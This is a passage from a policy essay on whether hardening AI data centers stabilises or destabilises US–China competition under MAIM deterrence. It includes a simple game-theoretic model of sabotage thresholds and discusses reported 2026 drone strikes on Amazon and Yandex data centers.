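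The reading is stronger if it compares the data center to a weapons plant instead of a hostage. Hendrycks and Khoja already do something similar when they liken MAIM to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program. The enemies of a country with a uranium enrichment plant want the plant gone because of what it will produce, and burying it makes them more worried about the product. The four steps still hold under this comparison, but only for data centers whose product a rival has reason to fear, which is a much smaller class than data centers in general.

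### Exposed compute as a target for a first strike

The silo reading starts from the owner's dependence on its compute:

1. States come to rely on compute, for their armed forces or simply to keep up with their rivals.
2. If the compute is exposed, a rival can gain a lot by destroying it at the start of a conflict.
3. The owner knows this and has a reason to act before it loses the compute.
4. Protection removes the rival's gain, and with it the owner's hurry.

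Mazarr uses this logic against MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could get away with a first strike. MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because it relies on first strikes for enforcement. Each government would have to watch the other's AI projects constantly and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues earlier called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

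Second-strike logic does not carry over directly to data centers, though, because a silo matters for letting its owner retaliate after an attack, which a data center does not do. The United States could lose every AI chip it owns and still launch missiles from its submarines. That loss would be a disaster for the American economy and perhaps for its conventional forces, but a president facing it would have less reason to panic than one about to lose the nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that MAIM does not depend on retaliation.

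The comparison with a silo also leaves out how the danger changes over time. A missile is about as dangerous after another year in its silo, but an AI project may become far more dangerous in that time, particularly if it is a recursion. Strategists distinguish preemptive attacks, launched because an enemy is about to strike, from preventive attacks, launched because fighting later would be worse. Hardening a silo works well against preemption, since neither side loses anything by waiting, but it does much less against prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM a form of preemption, but in these terms most of what they describe is preventive, because the rival fears what the project will become. Hardening such a project gives the rival even more reason to fear waiting.

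Attacks may also be less likely than the silo reading assumes. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. If they are right, protection would somewhat reduce an already small risk. That could still be worth the money, given how bad a war between nuclear powers would be, but the argument for protecting data centers would be weaker than the one Cold War strategists made for protecting silos.

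### How one defense can calm a crisis and speed up a race

Separating crisis stability from race stability resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose the United States builds a second site that can take over a training run within days if the first site is lost. A Chinese strike on the first site would then delay the run by a few days instead of a year, and would still risk war. The second site therefore improves crisis stability, because in a standoff over Taiwan, Chinese commanders would have little reason to strike the data center and American commanders would have little reason to act early for fear of a strike.

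But an American government with a spare site could also start a recursion without expecting to lose it. Chinese leaders would know that sabotage was no longer much use and would have to push their own AI program harder, so the spare site would worsen race stability. The silo reading is correct about the first effect, and the city reading is correct about the second.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a similar tradeoff in nuclear strategy, in a world where AI has made decoys and deception so good that nobody is sure what forces the other side has. Such lasting uncertainty may encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but it may also discourage a first strike, because the attacker can't be confident of hitting the right targets. The same should hold for compute, since a planner who doesn't know which of a dozen sites holds the important project will hesitate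 to attack any of them, but will also tend to assume that the project is further along than it is.

Leaving data centers exposed can encourage racing. Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent the attack. Exposed compute is therefore in danger only until the project succeeds, which gives its owner a reason to finish as fast as possible. A government with well-protected compute can stop for safety tests without expecting to lose everything if they take three months. It might do so if it had been racing out of fear and now felt safe, but a government racing to dominate would carry on.

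It also matters which state owns the compute. MAIM's proponents mostly worry that a trailing state will attack the leader to stop it from pulling further ahead. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is relatively more likely in the opposite case, when a state that already has AGI attacks others to remain the only one. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, American leaders might be tempted to wreck Chinese data centers while they still had the advantage. Hardening those data centers would reduce the temptation and reassure Chinese leaders that they had time to catch up. A rule against fortification would leave China exposed to the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. It would also expose American data centers, but a country with AGI might be much better at stopping attacks.

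For the leading state, the benefit to crisis stability could be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A perfect defense of data centers and model weights would remove both hopes, leaving Russia as frightened as before but with only more violent ways to act on its fear. This is a good reason to doubt that invulnerable compute would obviously contribute to peace, but a weaker objection to ordinary protection, which makes sabotage harder while leaving a rival some hope that it could work.

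How to weigh the two kinds of stability depends on what one expects to happen. Mueller notes that AI facilities could be attacked in a war unrelated to AI, such as one over Taiwan, to pressure or weaken the enemy. Anyone who considers such a war the main danger should want protected compute, while those who expect a government to attempt a recursion soon should worry more that protection would encourage the attempt.

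### Plans for protecting compute

The name of the AGI Rideout strategy resembles a term from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. A country can do this only if enough of its forces survive. Frelinger and Mueller say they drew on the developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that its adversaries get from AI.

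These countermeasures deserve more attention than they get in the argument about data centers. If the United States could weaken the effect of a rival's new weapons, it would have less reason to sabotage the project that produced them, and it could survive both an attack and losing the race. Frelinger and Mueller do not propose limiting the pace of AI progress, so a government could follow their advice without giving up anything it wanted to build. Rivals may find such countermeasures less reassuring, because Chinese leaders might see an American program to counter Chinese AI weapons as one to defeat China's armed forces.

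Mueller's earlier chapter sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI projects into protecting them, threatening to respond, and reassuring the rival. Protection has the advantage of being unconditional. A buried cable or a spare data center helps whatever the attacker believes about American resolve, while threats have to be credible and promises have to be trusted. But the owner has to pay for protection up front, and there is a great deal to protect. An attacker can go after chip factories, power lines, software or individual researchers, so a defense that leaves some of them open may achieve little. Private companies will also resist measures that slow them down unless someone convinces them of the need.

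Protection is also much better at deterring some attacks than others. Mueller observes that making an attack unlikely to succeed deters it only if the attacker has something to lose by trying. A missile strike on American soil would be extremely risky, so even a moderate chance of failure should make an attacker hesitate. A hacker may have so little to lose that an attempt is worth making even at slim odds. Passive defenses can limit the damage from a successful hack, but the attempts will continue.

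Mueller acknowledges the conflict with MAIM, writing that "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But he thinks the conflict is milder than it sounds, because most ways of protecting an AI ecosystem provide little offensive military power to frighten a rival. A backup generator, for example, can't be used to invade a country. This is true, but it does not fully answer the city reading. The interceptors McNamara opposed couldn't be used to invade a country either. The Soviets worried about what the United States might do while protected by them, and a rival who fears a recursion will have the same worry about a protected data center. Mueller's point is much stronger for data centers that are not doing anything alarming.

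Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, puts protection at the center of a broader policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would collect as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI programs and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. It would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the whole society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. An attacker would also face retaliation by a wide range of means, which gives the plan the second strike that Mazarr thinks MAIM lacks.

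Mazarr can recommend all this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, over a long period and at different times in different fields. If so, no single month would offer a chance at permanent dominance, and protecting compute would not let anyone win outright. In early 2026, he reported that Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual too. If he is wrong about the pace, his plan has the weakness that the city reading identifies. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change the calculation for both governments.

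Patell and Guest's doubts about promises of restraint also apply to the promises in Mazarr's plan. American voters, for instance, might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. A Chinese promise not to sabotage American AI has a different weakness, because China would have to keep the promise just when it expected to be dominated. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, so the plan relies heavily on resilience, which does not require either side to trust the other.

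Mazarr wants each side to feel confident that it knows what the other is doing, but he also recommends concealment. If both governments hide their projects well, neither can have that confidence. Hardening and spare capacity would fit his plan better than hiding, because they can protect a site even if everybody knows where it is and what it is for.

Wildeford and Delaney go further, with an option that combines hardening, secrecy and the threat of massive retaliation. The combination makes sense because security and threats prevent different attacks. According to Mueller, the American nuclear arsenal probably already deters large strikes on American infrastructure, but a nuclear threat isn't believable against attacks that are too small or too hard to trace. Good security could stop many of those attacks, while the threat of retaliation would deter missile strikes.

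In the comments under their essay, a defender of MAIM called such threats "effective hardening" and considered them plausible but destabilizing. They reveal a gap in the proposed ban on fortification. A government could leave its data centers visible and unfortified but still protect them by threatening severe retaliation for any attack, and satellite images would show no violation.

Of the plans for protection, this one does the most harm to race stability. Wildeford and Delaney say openly that it keeps the option of a decisive American victory. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a milder version, in which the United States would commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified policy, while the public statement would be short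 and deliberately less specific. A threat of sanctions is more credible than a threat of nuclear war over a data center. It might deter a government that wanted a commercial advantage, but is unlikely to deter one that thought its survival was at stake.

### Hardened projects that nobody can see into

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the case for protection by arguing that "an opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence would instead invite panic and uncontrolled escalation." They picture each government unable to tell how close the other is to superintelligence or to respond in a limited way. Under MAIM, a worried government could start with a minor act of sabotage, which would slow the project and communicate its alarm. If every project is strongly defended, minor sabotage may fail, leaving the government to choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic.

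This is the best argument against Wildeford and Delaney's option, which is hardened and opaque by design. It works less well against protection in general, because hardness and opacity are separate properties. During the Cold War both superpowers hardened their missile silos, but each could still count the other's silos by satellite, and the hardening caused no panic. A data center with no hardening can also be completely opaque. Anyone can photograph the building, but nobody can tell from the photograph whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI.

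A government could in principle harden its data centers and also let rivals verify what happens in them. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves favor transparency, and they list AI-assisted inspections of data centers among their measures. A hardened data center that rivals can inspect would cause less panic than an unhardened one that they can't. MAIM's proponents could reply that inspection is not worth much without the ability to act, since a rival who watched a recursion begin inside a hardened data center would be unable to stop it. That is a fair reply if the data center is impregnable, but if it is only hard to destroy, the rival keeps some leverage and also gets the warning.

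### A hospital, a military cluster and a secret project

How useful each reading is depends on what the compute is for. Take a commercial cloud provider whose data centers store a hospital's records and run the software that reads its scans. Patients depend on these data centers as people depend on a city, but they do not deter anyone from racing. If the provider adds a backup site or protects its power supply, no foreign government loses a way to stop a bid for superintelligence. The protection slightly improves crisis stability and does not affect race stability. It also helps against attackers who have no interest in MAIM, such as Iran when it bombed Amazon's data centers.

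Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals spare everyday AI services, and that developers build the data centers most likely to become targets far from cities. Mueller mentions that a state can strengthen threats of retaliation by doing the opposite and placing valuable assets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. If everybody agreed not to attack data centers that serve hospitals, a government that wanted to hide a dangerous project would have a strong reason to rent space in one of those centers, even though that could endanger patients.

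One way around this is to protect the use of AI instead of its development. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. They would be strictly partitioned and use one-way data links, so that even a capable foreign intelligence service would struggle to steal or tamper with the models. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. These protections would not stop a missile, so they interfere less with MAIM than a bunker would. But the facilities would also be well suited to a recursion, which would consist largely of thousands of copies of a finished model doing research.

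A military AI cluster, such as one that sorts satellite images and helps commanders direct drones, resembles a missile silo more than a city. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that rivals will consider targeting data centers that train and serve military AI, and compares this to Cold War target lists of airfields, nuclear silos and their support facilities. An enemy could gain a lot by destroying the cluster in the first hour of a war, and the cluster's owner would feel pressure to use its forces before losing the ability to coordinate them. Hardening the cluster or giving it a backup relieves that pressure.

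Airfields may be the better comparison, though, because bombers, like the cluster, can be used either to retaliate or to start a war. If the cluster supports early warning, or helps commanders stay in touch with their forces after an attack, protecting it should reassure both sides. If it tracks the enemy's missile submarines, protecting it threatens the enemy's ability to retaliate, which makes the cluster more like the radar of a missile defense system than a silo. According to the Modern War Institute essay, very advanced AI might be able to find submarines from tiny disturbances in the sea, but AI would probably also help submarines hide. Race stability is also at risk, because a military cluster may have plenty of spare capacity in peacetime, and the armed forces could lend it to AI developers without moving any chips.

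The city reading is most convincing for a secret recursion project. The rival's fear is justified, the project becomes more dangerous each month it survives, and the defense protects exactly the activity that MAIM is meant to deter. While the project stays hidden, its bunker neither provokes nor deters anyone. When the rival finds out, it learns all at once that a recursion is under way, that the project's owner lied, and that ordinary sabotage may not work. It would then be under more pressure to attack than if it had watched an exposed project from the beginning.

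Even a bunker that no weapon could penetrate would improve crisis stability only in a narrow sense. A rival would gain nothing by bombing it, but might still gain by attacking something else, such as the power grid or the chip supply, or by threatening nuclear war unless the owner shut the project down. If the project eventually gave its owner a decisive advantage, the months of peace secured by the bunker would have made that advantage possible. Someone who likens data centers to missile silos could answer that a rival with protected compute of its own would be less desperate, but this helps only if the rival is close behind.

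Secrecy also endangers sites that have nothing to do with the recursion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a state that knows its opponent has started hiding its most advanced work and mistakenly concludes that the work is happening in a particular data center. To maintain deterrence, the state might fire missiles at the wrong building and risk nuclear escalation for nothing. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar argument in AI Frontiers, warning that states could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake normal activity for one. The hospital's cloud provider has a good reason to harden its data centers if a neighbor might be hiding a recursion, but a rival searching for the hidden project would probably start with the hardened buildings.

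The three cases also overlap, because many of the same chips can be used for all three. An owner could switch a data center from hospital records to military analysis, or from military analysis to a recursion, by changing the software. The building would look the same from outside, so unless the rival could check what was running inside, it would have to judge the data center by the most dangerous use it could imagine.

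## How much defense it takes to change a rival's decision

A rival that suspects a data center of hosting a recursion must still consider whether an attack would work. Defenses lower the odds of success, and the argument against fortification assumes that lower odds mean less restraint. A small model suggests that this depends on how far the odds fall. The model's numbers are only illustrative, since real odds depend on how well interceptors, concrete and repair crews perform.

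### Two decisions and two thresholds

Suppose one state, the racer, is deciding whether to sprint for superintelligence, and a rival is deciding whether to sabotage the project. The disabling chance, *s*, is the rival's estimate of the probability that its sabotage would stop the project long enough to matter. For now, assume the racer shares this estimate and each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose.

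The racer gains *V* if its project succeeds, loses *L* if the rival disables it, and gets *W* if it holds back. If it expects an attack, racing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sL* on average. This is more than *W* only if

*s* < (*V* − *W*) / (*V* + *L*).

An attack costs the rival *K*, which includes retaliation and the risk of a wider war, whether or not the attack works. If it works, it averts a harm *H*, which is what the rival would suffer from the racer's dominance. The rival therefore attacks only if *sH* is more than *K*, or

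*s* > *K* / *H*.

Now let *V* = 100, *L* = 20, *W* = 30, *H* = 100 and *K* = 40. The racer's threshold is 70/120, or about 0.58, and the rival's is 0.40. If *s* is above 0.58, the rival would attack, so the racer does better by holding back, which is the restraint that MAIM is meant to produce. If *s* is between 0.40 and 0.58, the rival still gains by attacking, but the racer does better by racing even if it is attacked, so the racer races and the rival attacks. If *s* is below 0.40, the rival does not attack and the racer races.

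Suppose *s* is 0.9 for an exposed data center. Modest defenses that lower it to 0.7 change nobody's decision. Better defenses that lower it to 0.5 lead to an attack, and a bunker that lowers it to 0.3 leads to an unopposed race. So people who think defenses undermine deterrence and people who think they prevent attacks can both be right, about different amounts of defense. Frelinger and Mueller, who want AI infrastructure to be so resilient that attacking it is pointless, need to get *s* below the rival's threshold. If their program runs out of money halfway, it could leave the country worse off than if it had never started.

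The racer gains little in the middle zone. At 0.5, racing is worth 40 to it, only 10 more than restraint. The rival loses 40 by attacking and still suffers the harm of 100 half the time, so its expected loss is 90. It would lose nothing if the racer held back. The rival would therefore pay the racer much more than 10 to do so, if it could trust the racer to keep the bargain.

### What makes an attack expensive

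If the rival must give up 70 instead of 40 to attack, its threshold rises to a 0.70 chance of success, above the racer's 0.58. The war zone disappears, because any attack worthwhile for the rival is too likely to succeed for racing to be worthwhile. But deterrence now fails below 0.70. At 0.65, the racer would hold back if it expected an attack, but it doesn't expect one because the threat is no longer credible.

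| Disabling chance | If an attack costs the rival 40 | If an attack costs the rival 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Racer holds back | Racer holds back |
| 0.65 | Racer holds back | Racer races unopposed |
| 0.5 | Racer races, rival attacks | Racer races unopposed |
| 0.3 | Racer races unopposed | Racer races unopposed |

A government that threatens severe retaliation for sabotage is trying to raise *K*. If it succeeds, the result is less war and more racing. Mazarr claims in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, which amounts to saying that *K* is greater than *H*. In that case the rival never attacks, however exposed the data center is, so there is no deterrent for defenses to undermine.

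A smaller *H* has a similar effect. If the rival shares James Fearon's view, in Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, and puts *H* at 50, it won't accept a loss of 40 from attacking unless the attack has at least an 80 percent chance of working. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the rival might steal the leader's model, and that possibility would reduce *H* too.

How much retaliation adds to *K* depends on what it would destroy. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice a less valuable asset to destroy a more valuable one of its opponent's. If China is behind and expects the United States to respond by destroying Chinese data centers, that may add little to the cost, because China was not going to win the race with them anyway. The United States would have to credibly threaten something China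 values more.

The cost of attacking can also fall suddenly. Delaney remarks that if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Suppose *K* is 70 in peacetime and 40 once the two countries are at war. A project with a disabling chance of 0.5 is then safe in peacetime but becomes a target when the war starts, even though its defenses haven't changed. A government could correctly calculate and choose a level of protection that prevents both war and sabotage, and still end up in the middle zone because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

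Defenses can hardly discourage some kinds of sabotage because attempting them takes so few resources. If the rival loses 5 by attempting a hack, it will keep trying until its chance of success falls below 5 percent. The middle zone then runs from 5 to 58 percent, but the racer tolerates the constant sabotage there, which is too minor to call a war.

### Attacking before the defenses are finished

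The analysis so far assumes that defenses appear instantly, but real ones take years to build. A hardened site stays open to sabotage throughout its construction, which MAIM's proponents count in their favor. But it also means that a rival who wants to sabotage the site has to act before the defenses are finished.

Suppose an attack has a 0.9 chance of disabling its target today, and will have a 0.5 chance once the defenses are finished. The rival doesn't yet know whether the project will prove threatening, and puts the probability at *p*. If it attacks now, it loses 40 for certain and averts an expected harm of 90*p*, for a net gain of 90*p* − 40. If it waits, it finds out whether the project is threatening and attacks only if it is. That later attack would avert an expected harm of 50 and lose 40, for a net gain of 10, so the expected gain from waiting is 10*p*. Attacking now is better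 if 90*p* − 40 is more than 10*p*, which requires *p* to be above 0.5.

If the defenses would only reduce the disabling chance to 0.8, the later attack would be worth 40, and the rival attacks now only if *p* is above 0.8. More generally, as long as a later attack would still be worthwhile, the rival attacks now if

*p* > *K* / (*K* + *H* × the expected fall in *s*).

If nobody is building defenses, *s* doesn't fall, and the rival always waits, because attacking now would require *p* to exceed 1, which is impossible. This is a good argument for MAIM's proposal to leave data centers exposed, since a rival that can sabotage a project next year has no need to do it today. But the argument is much weaker against modest defenses than against ambitious ones, which may lead the rival to attack a project that had almost an even chance of being harmless.

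Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives a very similar account of preventive war. War is costly, so two governments can normally find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But if one of them is growing stronger, it cannot bind itself to honor the settlement later, and the other may fight now to avoid the worse terms it expects. Fearon showed that fighting can be rational when the declining state expects to lose a lot of power relative to the cost of war. In the model, the loss of power is the fall in *s* multiplied by *H*, and the cost of war is *K*.

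This is why the bargain described earlier is hard to strike. The racer could promise never to run a recursion behind its new defenses, and the rival might offer a lot in return. But the racer would have to keep that promise after the defenses were finished, when the rival had lost its best means of enforcing it.

Building slowly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the owner adds one layer of protection a year, and each layer lowers by 0.1 the chance that an attack disables the site. No single layer justifies an attack unless *p* is above 0.8, but a rival that foresees four layers will compare today's site with the finished one. A believable commitment to stop after the first layer would help.

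Construction may also raise *p* because, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, it can reveal a state's intentions. How much it reveals depends on how often states with harmless projects fortify them. Suppose the rival starts with *p* at 0.3, and 90 percent of states with threatening projects would fortify them. If only 30 percent of states with harmless projects would do the same, seeing construction raises *p* to 0.56, which is enough for an attack in the example where *s* will fall to 0.5. If 80 percent would, perhaps because they fear attacks like Iran's on Amazon, *p* rises only to about 0.33.

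A norm against fortifying data centers would therefore make every violation more alarming, which is useful if the violator is planning a recursion but dangerous if it is a cloud company worried about drones.

### Whether halting costs as much as being sabotaged

All of this assumes that the racer can be deterred. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected to MAIM that halting a project is as bad for the racer as having it sabotaged. This amounts to setting *L* and *W* to zero. The racer's threshold becomes *V*/*V*, or 1, so it races unless sabotage is certain to succeed, because even a 5 percent chance of winning 100 is better than a certain zero.

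If this objection is right, deterrence fails with or without defenses, but defenses still affect whether there is a war. The rival attacks whenever *s* is above 0.40, so the middle zone, where racing leads to attack, now runs from 0.40 to 1. Data centers would stay in that zone unless they had strong defenses. Someone who accepts the objection should therefore be quite worried by a ban on fortification, because it would keep both countries there.

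The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. By that definition, sabotage deters a rival from racing only if the rival ends up worse off than if it had held back.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply, because they want the threat tied to especially risky methods, such as recursion. A state that gives up recursion can keep its cloud companies, ordinary AI research and chips, which it may lose if it provokes an attack. *W* would then be well above zero, and *L* might be too, meaning that the state would lose much less by halting than by being sabotaged.

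This is persuasive if saboteurs spare ordinary projects and the racer regards ordinary AI as a decent second best. It will not persuade a government that thinks only superintelligence matters, because it places little value on what it would keep. With *W* at zero and *L* still at 20, the racer goes ahead whenever the chance of being disabled is below 0.83.

Hendrycks and Khoja also rely on hardening being expensive. Suppose the defenses that reduce the disabling chance to 0.5 cost the racer 20. Racing with them is then worth 40 − 20 = 20, less than the 30 it would get from restraint, so a state that wants defenses only to race won't build them. The cost lowers its threshold from 0.58 to 0.42.

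But the expense of defenses discourages racing only before they are built. Afterward, their owner has spent the 20 whether or not it races, and the threshold returns to 0.58. A government that fortified its data centers against terrorists could later decide to race without paying more for protection. The expense deters longer if it recurs every year, for instance because security rules slow the researchers down.

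### When governments misjudge the defenses

The racer and the rival will rarely agree on the disabling chance, *s*. Suppose the racer believes its bunker has brought *s* down to 0.5, but the rival has found a flaw in the cooling system and correctly puts it at 0.8. The racer goes ahead, expecting an even chance of success, and the rival attacks. If the racer had known about the flaw, it would have held back. The rival can't easily reveal the flaw, because the racer would fix it. Fearon's 1995 article treats this as another general cause of war, in which governments have private information about their strength and good reasons not to reveal it.

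A rival that overestimates the defenses is dangerous mainly during construction. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the project will prove threatening. If it believes the defenses will lower an attack's chance of disabling the project to 50 percent, it attacks now. If the true figure is 80 percent, it should have waited, and the owner has provoked an attack by building defenses that would hardly have protected the project. After construction, the same mistake would discourage the rival from attacking, which may tempt some owners to exaggerate their defenses.

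Governments can also misjudge the cost of attacking. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so the United States might wrongly conclude that China is bluffing. Suppose the disabling chance is 0.65 and American leaders think an attack would cost China 70, but China puts the cost at 40. The Americans race because they expect no attack, and China attacks. They would have held back if they had known the true cost. Delaney suggests that China could show it is serious by escalating gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage.

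These mistakes count against even modest defenses, because a defense that would change nothing between well-informed governments can still use up the margin for error that less informed ones need. At a disabling chance of 0.9, the racer can underestimate it by 0.3 and still hold back. At 0.65, underestimating it by 0.1 is enough to start a war. MAIM's proponents could fairly say that they want to preserve this margin. But a similar margin exists at the other end, where a project with a disabling chance of 0.1 is safe even if the rival thinks it is 0.3.

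Misjudging a rival's AI project can be as dangerous as misjudging the bunker that protects it. Writing in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress toward superintelligence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips and inferring that it was rushing to build superintelligence when it was preparing a national cloud computing service.

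In the earlier example, waiting was valuable because the rival would find out whether the project was threatening. If it expected to learn nothing, it would have no reason to wait and would attack whenever 90*p* was more than 40, or *p* was above about 0.44. That threshold is lower than the 0.5 for ambitious defenses, and it applies even if nobody is building any. A rival that can't tell what a project is doing may therefore be more likely to attack than one that can see both the project and the defenses being built around it.

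The speed of a breakthrough matters for a similar reason. Arnold worries that one could come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. If the rival has only an even chance of noticing in time, waiting is worth half as much, and the rival attacks an undefended site now when *p* is above about 0.62. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would make waiting safer.

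Arnold also describes a spiral that the model leaves out, because only one of its two states has a project. If both have one, each may strike first because it fears the other is about to attack. Each also has a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, so neither would be very reassured if the other seemed far behind.

### A race without sabotage

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) models a race in which two states decide when to deploy AGI. Neither can attack the other, and preemption means deploying first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and gives the leader a prize *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses *D*. In the simplest version, the follower gets no share of the prize, so leading is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and following is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*.

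The catastrophe harms both states equally, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead whenever *πV* is more than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be. For example, if *π* is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the state deploys if the prize is worth more than 20, even though it expects to lose by deploying if the prize is worth less than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the suicide region. Doubling *D* raises the top of the region to 220 but doesn't make either state wait.

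The threat of sabotage works differently because the damage would fall on the racer alone and so wouldn't cancel out. The threat resembles one of Tan's remedies, in which a developer posts capital and forfeits it by deploying without safety certification. Sabotage is a much cruder penalty, since it would hit careful developers too. Still, Tan's model supports MAIM's case by showing how two states might race toward a disaster that both fear unless something penalizes the one that goes first. Strong defenses against sabotage would remove that penalty.

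But the result depends on the assumption that the race is already under way and that the other state will deploy if this one doesn't. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the risk from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. This restraint doesn't depend on sabotage, so fortifying a data center would not remove the reason for restraint.

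Tan also finds that good monitoring could calm the early part of a race but set off a sprint at the end, when the trailing state sees that its rival is about to deploy and rushes out an unsafe system first. If the trailing state could still sabotage the leader, it would have an alternative to rushing, which is another argument for leaving compute exposed.

Tan also suggests that the winner share the prize. If the follower can count on half of it, being first brings no advantage and neither state has a reason to hurry. In the threshold model, a promised share of the benefits raises *W*. If the value of restraint rises from 30 to 50, the racer's threshold falls from 0.58 to 0.42, and the war zone almost disappears without anyone making a data center easier to destroy. The difficulty is again commitment, because nobody could force the winner to share once it had won.

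## What air defense, hardening and burial can protect

In the model, bunkers and interceptors matter only because they lower the chance that an attack disables a data center. How far they can lower it in practice depends on the weapons and buildings involved. The best evidence comes from two wars in 2026, in which Iran and Ukraine attacked large commercial data centers.

### Amazon in the Gulf and Yandex in Russia

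The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage (Fortune, 2026).

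Amazon designs its systems to survive the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again in July, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that in September Amazon gave up on data it had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. Most customers had moved their work to other regions by then, but the buildings had been out of action for half a year.

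The UAE had good air defenses. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) mentions its Patriot, THAAD and M-SAM II systems, all of which can intercept ballistic missiles. In the first days of the war, the defense ministry counted 689 Iranian drones, of which defenders intercepted 645 and 44 came down inside the country (Al Jundi, *Ministry of Defence*). About a week later, the Emirati newspaper Aletihad gave totals of 1,475 drones, 90 of which had landed in the country. In both counts, about 6 percent got through. A government at war has reasons to exaggerate its successes, and national totals don't show how well the defenses covered Amazon's buildings. But even if the figures are accurate, stopping 94 percent of the drones did not protect those buildings.

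In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six main data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in four nights. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026) cites satellite images showing that a wing of the data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, burned down. A site in Vladimir also shut down, and one in Kaluga lost several modules. Yandex had regularly rehearsed losing one data center and shifting its work to the other five, but after the third strike it ran out of spare capacity, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. Meduza expects a full recovery to take months.

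The damage to AI research may last longer. All three Yandex supercomputers are out of service, and Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) says that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

Yandex's sites had much weaker defenses than the UAE. Videos show people or automatic turrets firing small arms at the drones. Meduza concludes that Russia can't afford layered drone defenses anywhere except Moscow, and that guns at individual sites cannot stop a massed attack. Of the three main Yandex data centers that Ukraine had not hit by October 12, two are in towns near Moscow. This would be expected if good defenses lead attackers to choose other targets, though it may be a coincidence. Russia's digital minister soon announced plans to secure other Yandex sites with the defense ministry's help, as Feoktistov (2026) reports in *Russia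 Has Backed Itself into a Corner*.

None of these attacks aimed to stop a superintelligence project. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit Amazon because it supports the American military (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Kyiv described its strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers (Benson 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). Russia is also years behind the United States and China in AI, so the Yandex strikes should have minimal effect on the global race, according to *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations).

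Great powers have better weapons than drones, which are slow and carry small warheads. The United States and China have large numbers of accurate cruise and ballistic missiles. If drones can disable a data center for six months, missiles can too, which supports MAIM's claim that ordinary data centers are easy to sabotage. But Iran and Ukraine were attacking neighbors, and their drones could not cross the Pacific, so the strikes are much weaker evidence about a well-defended site in the middle of North America.

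### Why a leaky defense can still protect a data center

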